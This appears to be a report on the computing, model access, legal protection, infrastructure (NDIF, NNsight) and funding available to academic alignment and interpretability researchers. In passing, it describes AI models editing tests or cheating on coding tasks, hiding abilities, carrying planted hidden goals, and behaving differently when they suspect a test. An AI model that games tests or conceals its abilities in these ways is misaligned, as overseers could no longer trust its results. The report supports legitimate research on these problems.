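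University researchers have reached mixed conclusions about how useful interpretability research is. Orgad and colleagues, most of them academics, want the field to judge its work partly by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. At a 2025 ICML workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submissions drew a complaint from at least one reviewer about a lack of practical use. In a benchmark that compared ways of steering language models, writing a better prompt or training the model further often worked better than interpretability methods. But Orgad and colleagues also list successes, including a new kind of language model whose design drew on earlier discoveries about how existing models copy patterns.

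In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the newest large survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine whether understanding models makes them safer. They find uses in editing, steering and monitoring models, but leave open whether present methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence, and that interpretability takes people and money from other safety work.

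Universities could pursue full understanding by starting with very small models, which any group can afford, but the results come slowly and may look unimpressive to reviewers. Proxy tasks come with scores, baselines and quick results, but the most informative ones use models as strong as Sonnet 4.5. Model organisms can avoid the need for such strong models. In one experiment that the Google DeepMind team recommends as a proxy task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others, who did not know the goal, to find it. A university group could run the same experiment on a small open-weight model, with a known right answer and a score that does not rise merely because the model knows more.

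## Computing power and access to closed models

University groups can afford most kinds of alignment experiment on small models. Experiments on the newest models are harder to arrange, often for lack of permission rather than money, because companies decide which parts of a closed model outsiders may see.

### What experiments cost

The main cost of an experiment on an open-weight model is time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of reserving a machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, on Amazon's cloud for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. Buying the machine cost less than $200,000, or at most 57 cents per GPU-hour over five years of constant use, before electricity and staff.

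The table below uses a round $2 per GPU-hour. Prices have changed since 2024 and vary with the chip and the contract, so the figures are better for comparing experiments than for planning a budget. The last column gives the time each experiment would take on four GPUs, which is about what a typical academic can use.

The example that used the least computing power is *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a study of small language models trained from scratch. One set of 81 runs took about 45 hours on a single H100, a faster GPU than the A100, and another 218 runs took about 100 hours on an Apple computer. The two rows on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, come from Khandelwal and colleagues. They timed a few steps on Pythia, a family of open models, and extrapolated to the whole run. The rows marked "assumed" are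 illustrations.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost | Days on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 training runs with small models | 45 | $90 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning a mid-sized open model (assumed) | 480 | $960 | 5 |
| 1,000 attempts at coding tasks by a closed model, at $1 each (assumed) | none | $1,000 | none |
| Pre-training a model with 1 billion parameters | 1,728 | $3,500 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's budget for inventing a training method | 3,000 | $6,000 | 31 |
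| Pre-training a model with 6.9 billion parameters | 14,784 | $30,000 | 170 |
| Reinforcement learning on a large open model, 64 GPUs for two weeks (assumed) | 21,504 | $43,000 | 224 |

Cost depends more on the size of the model than on the technique. Pre-training the smaller Pythia model costs less than a tenth as much as the reinforcement learning run on a much larger one. A paper needs several runs, including some that fail, so it costs more than the figure in any single row.

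*ImpossibleBench*, the test of cheating on coding tasks, belongs in the prompting row because it only required sending tasks to models. With 1,000 attempts, a group could measure a cheating rate of about 50% to within roughly 3 percentage points. If longer tasks cost $50 per attempt, the same $1,000 would buy 20 attempts, and the margin would be about 22 points. Prompting research may therefore become more expensive as models take on longer tasks.

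Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, can produce surprising results for little money. In a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only when both models started from the same base model.

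Many university clusters are not useful for reinforcement learning on large models. A large model has to be split across several machines. In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of academics said their cluster could not run one job on more than one machine, a limit that more time on the same cluster would not remove.

### What academics have

That April 2024 survey remains the most widely cited on academic GPUs. It had 50 respondents at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 10% could use H100s, then the newest type. The team found respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, so the sample is not representative. But Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in November 2026, in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

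*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger and newer study, reached similar findings. It examined conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about large general models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that reported their GPUs used a median of four, and the surveyed projects lasted a median of 123 days. Of the 140 papers that could be checked, 65 had used more GPUs than they reported. The survey covered only finished papers, so it missed any project that a group abandoned for lack of computing.

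Companies are increasing their lead over universities in computing power. University clusters in the United States grow by about 18% a year and industry's by about 78%, according to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025). At those rates, the ratio of industry's computing power to universities' grows by about half every year. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 200,000 GPUs for Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, and 440 older ones for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Some public machines in Europe are much larger than Delta. Alps in Switzerland has 10,752 GPUs and JUPITER in Germany has 23,536, though scientists from many fields share them.

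The gap in computing power matters most for checking what companies claim. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that groups without industry-scale computing power can study small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge results about frontier ones. For example, a university group could test whether a new training method reduces cheating in a small model, but would have to take a company's word that it does so in a model a hundred times larger.

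It is less clear that more computing would make academic research better. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing tended to have more citations, but those institutions also have more famous researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences, reached the conclusion in its title. In an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, most academics did not name computing as a major reason they might leave for industry. The heaviest users of computing worried about it most, which fits Anca Dragan's reasons for joining Google DeepMind.

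### Shared computing

Public programmes could fill much of the gap for medium-sized experiments. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave $35 million for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run a permanent version. An older programme, ACCESS, gives scientists time on national supercomputers, but its current award ends in 2027. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on these national machines, so shared computing does not automatically reach the groups that have the least computing power themselves.

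Britain offers researchers a small and a large route to computing time on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer. The small one, run by the research funder UKRI, gives AI research projects of any kind up to 10,000 GPU-hours each over three months, enough to run between four and five GPUs constantly. This roughly doubles what a typical academic already has.

The large route, the *AI open access call* (2026), offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. The smallest award would be enough to do the reinforcement learning run in the table twice, and the largest would run 160 GPUs for a year. But the call had only about 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and a partly random draw could decide which strong proposals received time. The call closed on 17 July 2026.

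Its priority areas were materials science, fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Alignment was not among them, but AI for scientific discovery included new algorithms and software tools, so an alignment group could perhaps have applied by presenting its method as a tool for science. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and needed more to make progress, which makes the call a poor starting point for a group new to the subject.

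Alignment projects do better with funders that reserve computing for them. The UK AI Security Institute offers cloud computing and credits for closed models to projects in The Alignment Project, which made over 60 awards in its first round. Applications are closed, and the institute considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that contributed to the *Safetywashing* study, has lent GPUs free to machine learning safety researchers. In 2025, CAIS's *Compute Cluster* page listed 256 A100s. Running constantly for a year, they would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than the largest Isambard award.

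Nobody seems to have counted what share of the general public programmes goes to alignment research. Allen and Taufer do not divide NAIRR's teams by subject, and an interpretability project could appear under several headings.

### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a closed model. With black-box access, researchers send requests and read the responses. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's calculations, or the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets researchers examine and change the model's internals. The table applies these levels to the test-editing model.

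| Access | Depth | What a researcher could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | black-box | How often the model edits tests, and which instructions reduce it |
| Full reasoning text | black-box | Whether it wrote down a plan to cheat or misunderstood the task |
| Token probabilities | grey-box | How close it came to cheating when it did not |
| Fine-tuning | grey-box | Whether further training removes the habit, or brings out abilities the model had not shown |
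| Internals | white-box | Whether a signal inside the model precedes the edit |
| Training data | separate from depth | Whether the model had seen the task before, or learned the habit from examples |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A researcher who sees only the output has to sample many times to find a rare choice. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a researcher would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the answer depends on a single token, such as "yes" or "no", a researcher who can see the probabilities can read the risk from one request. The probabilities help less when the behaviour consists of hundreds of steps, as editing a test file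 may.

Reasoning text is easier to use but less reliable, because a model may leave out the real cause of its behaviour. Fine-tuning can show whether a model is hiding an ability. If a model does badly on questions about dangerous biology but improves sharply after a little training on a different set of questions, it probably had much of the knowledge already.

Access to a model's internals can correct a false result from other levels of access. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an outsider who saw only the outputs would have accepted a misleading 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. Most current outside evaluations nonetheless rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

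Companies have reasons to limit access to their models. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and warn that access to gradients could help someone reconstruct its weights. They think companies could reduce the risk by letting researchers run approved operations on company servers, so the weights never leave. This would still take staff time, and a company has little to gain from spending it on a student's paper. Open-weight models avoid the problem by giving everyone white-box access, though usually without the training data.

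### European rules for outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but does not list what each involves. Charnock and colleagues suggest that these correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which give evaluators increasing amounts of information about the model, but a company could defend a narrower reading.

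The code is more specific about time and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

Twenty business days is four weeks, less than a quarter of the length of the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey. A university group could use that time only if it had built its tests beforehand and its students could drop everything else when the model arrived. Full-time evaluators such as METR are much better placed to do this. The rules also concern evaluations of serious risks, so a professor with a general question about how models learn to deceive might not qualify.

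### Company schemes for researchers

Academics mostly get access to closed models by paying or applying for free credits. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits and lists alignment and interpretability among its interests. It reviews applications every three months and can take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so a student who just misses a review might wait nearly four months for credits that cover about as many attempts as the table's prompting row. The credits work only on publicly available models and expire after a year. Anthropic also offers free credits for safety and alignment research, but no access to unreleased models.

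Larger sums are available for using AI in science. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but the company's Fable models block professional questions about biology because the answers could also help someone make a weapon. A university team trying to measure how much Fable could help such a person would mostly be measuring the block. Anthropic is working with the US government on a scheme that would let life scientists use its Mythos models, which are as capable as Fable. It had enrolled the first participants when it announced the credits.

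Fellowships offer more help to fewer people. Anthropic's fellows receive advice from the company's researchers and about $15,000 of computing a month, so three months' allowance would pay for the reinforcement learning run in the table. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot safety fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 that provides a stipend, computing and mentors, but fellows cannot use OpenAI's internal systems.

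Access before release is rarer and comes with more conditions. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to test models such as o3-mini before the public had them. They could use the models only for safety research, and OpenAI could review their prompts and the models' answers and end their access. These conditions are understandable for an unreleased product, but they make it risky to base a thesis on an unreleased model.

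A researcher who receives an award may still be unable to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten academic access schemes in September. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted, and seven did not report whether researchers used what they received. Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for universities but found only three.

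In Lavinda's own case, the university caused the delay. Lavinda had received a workspace for 25 people, but the university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI products. The request covered only public or unrestricted information, but after 18 days it had received an automatic ticket and no decision. One case cannot show how common this is, but universities that already have a contract with an AI company and someone responsible for approving tools can probably use an award much sooner.

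### Legal protection for testing

Alignment researchers often have to make a model misbehave, and a company's terms may forbid that. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argued that researchers otherwise risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies protected people who reported security flaws, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, these protections did not cover research on safety and trustworthiness.

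CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes an Anthropic policy that protects testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability. The policy also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw without notifying the company. It might not protect an alignment study of how often a model lies to its user, because the study might find no such vulnerability and its purpose would be to publish the rate.

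In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. It covers unexpected behaviour as well as security flaws, so it is closer to what the letter asked for, but each company chooses whether to adopt it.

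In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy did not necessarily cover all AI research.

Copyright law also forbids people to bypass technical locks on protected works. In 2024, the government refused to exempt AI research from that ban, but it also clarified that common red-teaming techniques do not violate it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions closed in August 2026, and the first comments on ten groups of proposals are due on 7 December (U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026)). If an exemption for AI research is not among those ten,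 it will have to wait another three years.

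## Studying model internals with open weights and shared infrastructure

Open-weight models give university researchers full access to their internals. But the best ones need more GPU memory than most groups have, and findings from them may not hold for the strongest closed models.

### Activation patching

To find out what causes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the behaviour changes. A common method is activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into another.

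A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers updates these lists, partly by moving information between tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. The list for one token after one layer is the model's state at that point. The state of the last token after the last layer determines the next word.

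Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model keeps the location of a landmark while it reads a sentence. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the state at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" after, say, the sixth layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and check that it answers "Rome".
3. Run the second sentence again, but replace the state at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved one, then let the remaining layers finish as usual.
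4. See whether the answer has changed to "Paris".

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a working example on Llama 3.1 8B. They copy the model's internal state for the Colosseum into a sentence about the Louvre after the sixth layer. The answer changes from Paris to Rome, so the copied state was carrying the location.

The change may also be partial. The model gives every possible next word a score, so the researcher can compare the scores for Paris and Rome. In a hypothetical example, Rome leads by 4 points in the ordinary Colosseum run, and Paris leads by 4 in the Eiffel Tower run. If Paris leads by 2 after the patch, the difference has moved 6 of a possible 8 points, so the state accounts for about 75% of the effect.

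Repeating this at every layer and every token maps where the information is. A seven-token sentence in a 32-layer model takes 224 runs. In the later layers, copying the landmark's state often has no effect, because the model has already moved the information about the location to the end of the sentence, where it predicts the next word.

The same method could help explain why a model edits its tests. A researcher could prepare two versions of a coding task, one that the model solves honestly and one on which it cheats, and copy internal states from the honest run into the cheating run. If the model then stops cheating, the copied states influenced its choice. A detector trained to recognise cheating from the model's activations could not show this influence by itself, because it only identifies activations that correlate with cheating.

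The state copied in patching contains everything the model has worked out about the Eiffel Tower, so the researcher needs further sentences, such as "The Colosseum is made of", to distinguish the tower's location from its other properties. Patching also requires the two runs to correspond token by token, which is easy to arrange for short sentences but hard for an agent's log of several thousand tokens.

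### Why academics mostly study small models

Researchers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so the weights alone of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, take up 810 gigabytes. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each hold 320. Splitting a model across several machines also takes specialised engineering. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, estimated that research on models above about 100 billion parameters was out of reach for most academics.

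Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest model studied in each of 184 papers cited in a recent survey of interpretability. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

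The papers all came from one survey's citations, and some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand in full, so the gap is not due only to a lack of equipment. But if a behaviour such as deliberate deception appears only in capable models, much of this research could not have found it.

### How NDIF works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers look inside large open models that run on someone else's GPUs. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, directs it. He compares it to studying an AI "with its head stuck in an MRI machine", except that researchers can read every neuron at every moment. They can also change what they read. Its companion software, NNsight, extends PyTorch, the programming library that most machine-learning researchers already use. An experiment goes through five stages:

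1. The researcher writes the experiment as a few lines of code, for example to copy the sixth layer's state from one sentence to another. Nothing runs yet. NNsight supplies placeholders for the model's states and records what the code does with them.
2. NNsight turns the recording into an intervention graph, a diagram of operations joined by arrows. In the landmark example, one arrow reads the Eiffel Tower state out of the model and another writes it into the Colosseum run.
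3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. The researcher's computer has an outline of the model but none of its weights.
4. NDIF runs the graph on a copy of the model that is already in GPU memory. If the model is spread over several GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces of each state that the experiment needs, applies the change and splits the result up again.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

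The graph cannot contain loops, so a researcher can't write a value into the third layer that depends on the tenth layer of the same run, because the tenth layer has not been computed yet. The researcher can use two runs instead, which NNsight can send together as one request.

The researcher can test an experiment on a small model at home, then run nearly the same code on a large one by changing the model's name and adding an instruction to run it remotely. Users can also do more than read and copy a model's internal states. In one example, raising the activations of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes it complete "The truth is the" with "lie". In other examples, users train a small detector or a small add-on to the model.

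Researchers can share one copy of a model because the graph contains only permitted operations. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon let researchers run any code inside a model, so each user needed a separate copy for safety. On NDIF, each user's changes apply only to their own request.

### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a machine with four H100 GPUs and on NDIF, using a batch of 32 short prompts. The last column, calculated from their timings, gives the number of runs after which a group's own machine would be faster overall.

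| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | One run, own machine | One run, NDIF | Runs until own machine is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.07 s | 0.63 s | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 9 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | 114 |

NDIF saves the time spent loading the model, but each run takes longer because the request travels over the network. A full map of a seven-token sentence in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, needs 560 runs. That would take about 19 minutes on the group's own machine and 22 on NDIF. Speed is therefore a weak reason for a group with four H100s to use NDIF. The service matters to groups without that hardware, which were nine out of ten in the 2024 survey of academic computing.

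NDIF compares more favourably with Petals, an older system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changes the model's states on the server, while Petals has to send them to the user's computer and back.

These timings exclude waiting time. In a separate test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people sending small requests at once to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The system handled requests one at a time, although the team planned to process several together. Students in a class of 30 could therefore slow one another down considerably, especially if some sent long experiments.

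### Who uses NDIF, and who pays

NDIF is free, but only research and educational users with an American affiliation or collaborator can use its computers, according to *The Fabric*. Anyone, anywhere can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF's *Get Started* lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and several sizes of Llama 3.1. NDIF's home page also shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other models, including versions saved partway through training.

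According to a copy of NDIF's front page, the service runs on 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and four A40s in each of six others. These machines are a small part of Delta, the supercomputer in Illinois, which has eight of the H200 machines and 100 of the A40 machines, according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*. NDIF's eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1 but not both at once. That is probably why the page marks these two models as "warm" and the smaller Llama models as "hot".

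NDIF reports users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, and its citation page lists 32 papers that used the service. Silva and Oduro counted 761 interpretability papers. The two counts cover different venues and dates, but NDIF has contributed to only a small part of the field. Its effect on the size of the models academics study is still unknown, and repeating the survey of 184 papers with newer work would help measure it.

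The money comes from a $9 million National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, described in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*. NSF also supports Delta, and NDIF draws on the national AI research resource as well, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Nearly all of this infrastructure therefore depends on one public agency.

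If nobody replaced the grant, researchers would keep the software, because NDIF publishes the code for both NNsight and its servers. A group with good GPUs could still study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The shared copies of the largest models would disappear, and groups without GPUs would lose the most. Renting 32 GPUs all year at about $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $560,000. Another funder could afford that, but would also have to pay the engineers who maintain the system. Bau described the publicly funded service as a pilot for commercial or regulatory versions.

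### Models with published training data

A model's weights show what it has learned but not where it learned it. Fully open models also come with their training data and code. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) gives as examples Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the nonprofit Ai2, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Marin. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are only partly open in this sense, because the company releases much but not all of the data.

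Developers of fully open models often also publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A researcher who wants to know why a model agrees with users' mistakes could measure the habit at each checkpoint. The cause is probably in the text if the habit grows while the model is learning to predict text, and more likely in people's ratings if it jumps when training on those begins. The researcher could then remove the suspected examples, train again and see whether the habit still appears. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first stage of training costs about $3,500 on the earlier estimate, which some university groups could afford.

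Checkpoints take up a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters is 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a hundred are 1.4 terabytes. In August, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling its storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting the usual limits on download speed.

However, the strongest open models rarely come with their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. Lambert lists Moonshot's Kimi models, one of which currently leads the open-weight rankings, as released with weights only. Researchers therefore have to choose between a stronger model whose training data they can't trace and a weaker one whose whole training history they can study.

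### Credits for training open models

NDIF mainly helps people examine existing models. Much alignment research involves training them further, which many university clusters can't do for large models. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, runs the training on the company's hardware.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models, 50 times the maximum in OpenAI's credit scheme for researchers. It is also slightly more than the estimated $43,000 cost of two weeks of reinforcement learning on 64 GPUs, although Tinker's prices may differ.

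Several of the suggested topics are close to the centre of alignment. One is reward hacking, including how it changes as models become more capable and whether early signs can predict it. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The company wants to know whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause this by accident. It also asks whether a model that learned planning, tool use and specialist knowledge separately could combine them into dangerous behaviour it had never been shown.

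Other topics concern whether it is safe to release weights at all. The company wants safeguards that survive further training by people who download the model, and it suggests testing them against kinds of attack their designers had not seen. It recently released its own open-weight models, called Inkling, so it has a commercial interest in showing that releasing weights can be safe. But it would also welcome proof that such safeguards have limits, so an academic who found that every safeguard failed would still be answering one of its questions.

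A student could also train a model organism with Tinker credits and then use NNsight to look for the planted flaw.

### How far open models trail the frontier

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trailed closed ones. He took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

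When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so launch-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's estimate, based on METR's task-length data, is about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 on private ones, whose questions developers could not have used in training. *What comes next with open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives a range of 6–18 months for the whole history of open models. All of these estimates compare released models, so the gap to companies' internal models is larger.

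For academic interpretability, the delay in hosting models matters more than the delay in releasing them. Of the language models that NDIF advertises, Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and the newest, gpt-oss, in August 2025, 16 months ago. The strongest recent models may not fit on NDIF's hardware. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, twice the memory of NDIF's largest machine.

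### Whether findings transfer to closed models

Studying an open model is useful for alignment mainly if the results also hold for other models, including stronger ones. The technique that revealed Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of tests is simple enough to try on any open model, but the preference for owls passed only between models built on the same base. Methods may therefore transfer to closed models more reliably than specific findings.

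Differences in training could also limit how well findings from open models apply to commercial ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users, which developers of open models mostly can't collect. If so, a student who looked for the origin of flattery in an open model might miss the process that causes most of it in a commercial chatbot. Thinking Machines Lab considers it unsettled which surprising effects of fine-tuning are general and which are specific to one set-up.

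Researchers can partly test whether a result will hold for closed models by using NDIF to repeat the experiment on versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, then on a model from another developer. A result that holds in all of these models is more likely to hold for a closed model, and one that weakens steadily as the models get larger probably won't. To check directly, a company would have to run the experiment on its own model and publish the result, whatever it is. An intervention graph could make this easier by giving the company a precise description of the experiment, though somebody would have to find the matching layers in the new model.

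Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues hope that companies will eventually offer this kind of access themselves. Bau proposed limiting how much data each user can download to guard against theft of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. If the limit were 10 megabytes a day, 1,000 users working together would need about 200 days to copy the weights, and the host would probably notice.

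### Chinese models

Many of the open models that academics rely on are Chinese. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give two examples of interpretability research on capable models of moderate size, and both use Chinese models, Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B. DeepSeek-R1, one of the largest models on NDIF, is Chinese too.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees said in a report that American companies' growing use of such models was a security risk. According to the news site The Record, they recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. Mozilla had written in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

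The chairs' examples are companies, and most university research is funded by grants rather than contracts. But a similar rule for federal grants would affect NDIF immediately, because NDIF is publicly funded and hosts DeepSeek-R1. American academics would have to use models such as Ergo, which by Raschka's measure is about three months further behind than Kimi. They would also find it harder to compare new results with earlier studies of Qwen.

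Such a rule could also make the security problem worse. If American companies already use Chinese models, someone needs to check them for planted flaws, and university interpretability groups could not do so without running the models.

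## Public and philanthropic funding

Governments have recently begun to fund alignment research explicitly. Britain set up an international fund in July 2025, and the United States followed in mid-2026 with a programme aimed at national security. University interest in both far exceeds the money available, so a lack of willing applicants is no longer the main obstacle, but the grants may not turn applicants into alignment specialists.

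### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a British-led fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), opened with over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £12 million increase, according to UK AISI, or about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions.

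The fund was large by the standards of the field even at its launch, when £15 million was worth about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.)

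The UK AI Security Institute required applicants to address either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, or how to design systems that do not try. It favoured topics that it thought the safety community underrated. It invited both specialists and newcomers, and expected to need people "who may have never considered this topic before".

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the likelihood that someone could act on the results, and the strength of the team. They invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 applicants in eight countries.

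About 7.5% of applicants received a grant, compared with the 20–30% of papers that the main conferences accept. Most rejections came at the first stage, and about 59% of applicants who reached the second stage were successful. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. The average would be lower if the UK AI Security Institute kept some money back. In February the government described the £27 million as available, while the institute later described it as awarded.

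The 41 teams that failed at the second stage are better evidence of unmet demand than the 740 unsuccessful applications, because staff had judged the teams' ideas promising and helped to develop them. The 740 are a poor measure because a first-stage application takes much less work than a full proposal, and a group short of money has good reason to describe its existing research as alignment. Funding all 41 teams at the average rate would have cost about £18 million, more than the whole fund held at its launch. Some of their proposals probably deserved to fail, but some good ones may have failed at the first stage.

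### What the grants paid for

The institute and several recipients have described ten of the awards. University professors lead eight of them, and a ninth went to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, whose group leaders are also affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Universities tend to announce grants, so these ten probably overstate the academic share, but they do show that the money attracted university professors.

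The tenth went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, hoping to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims.

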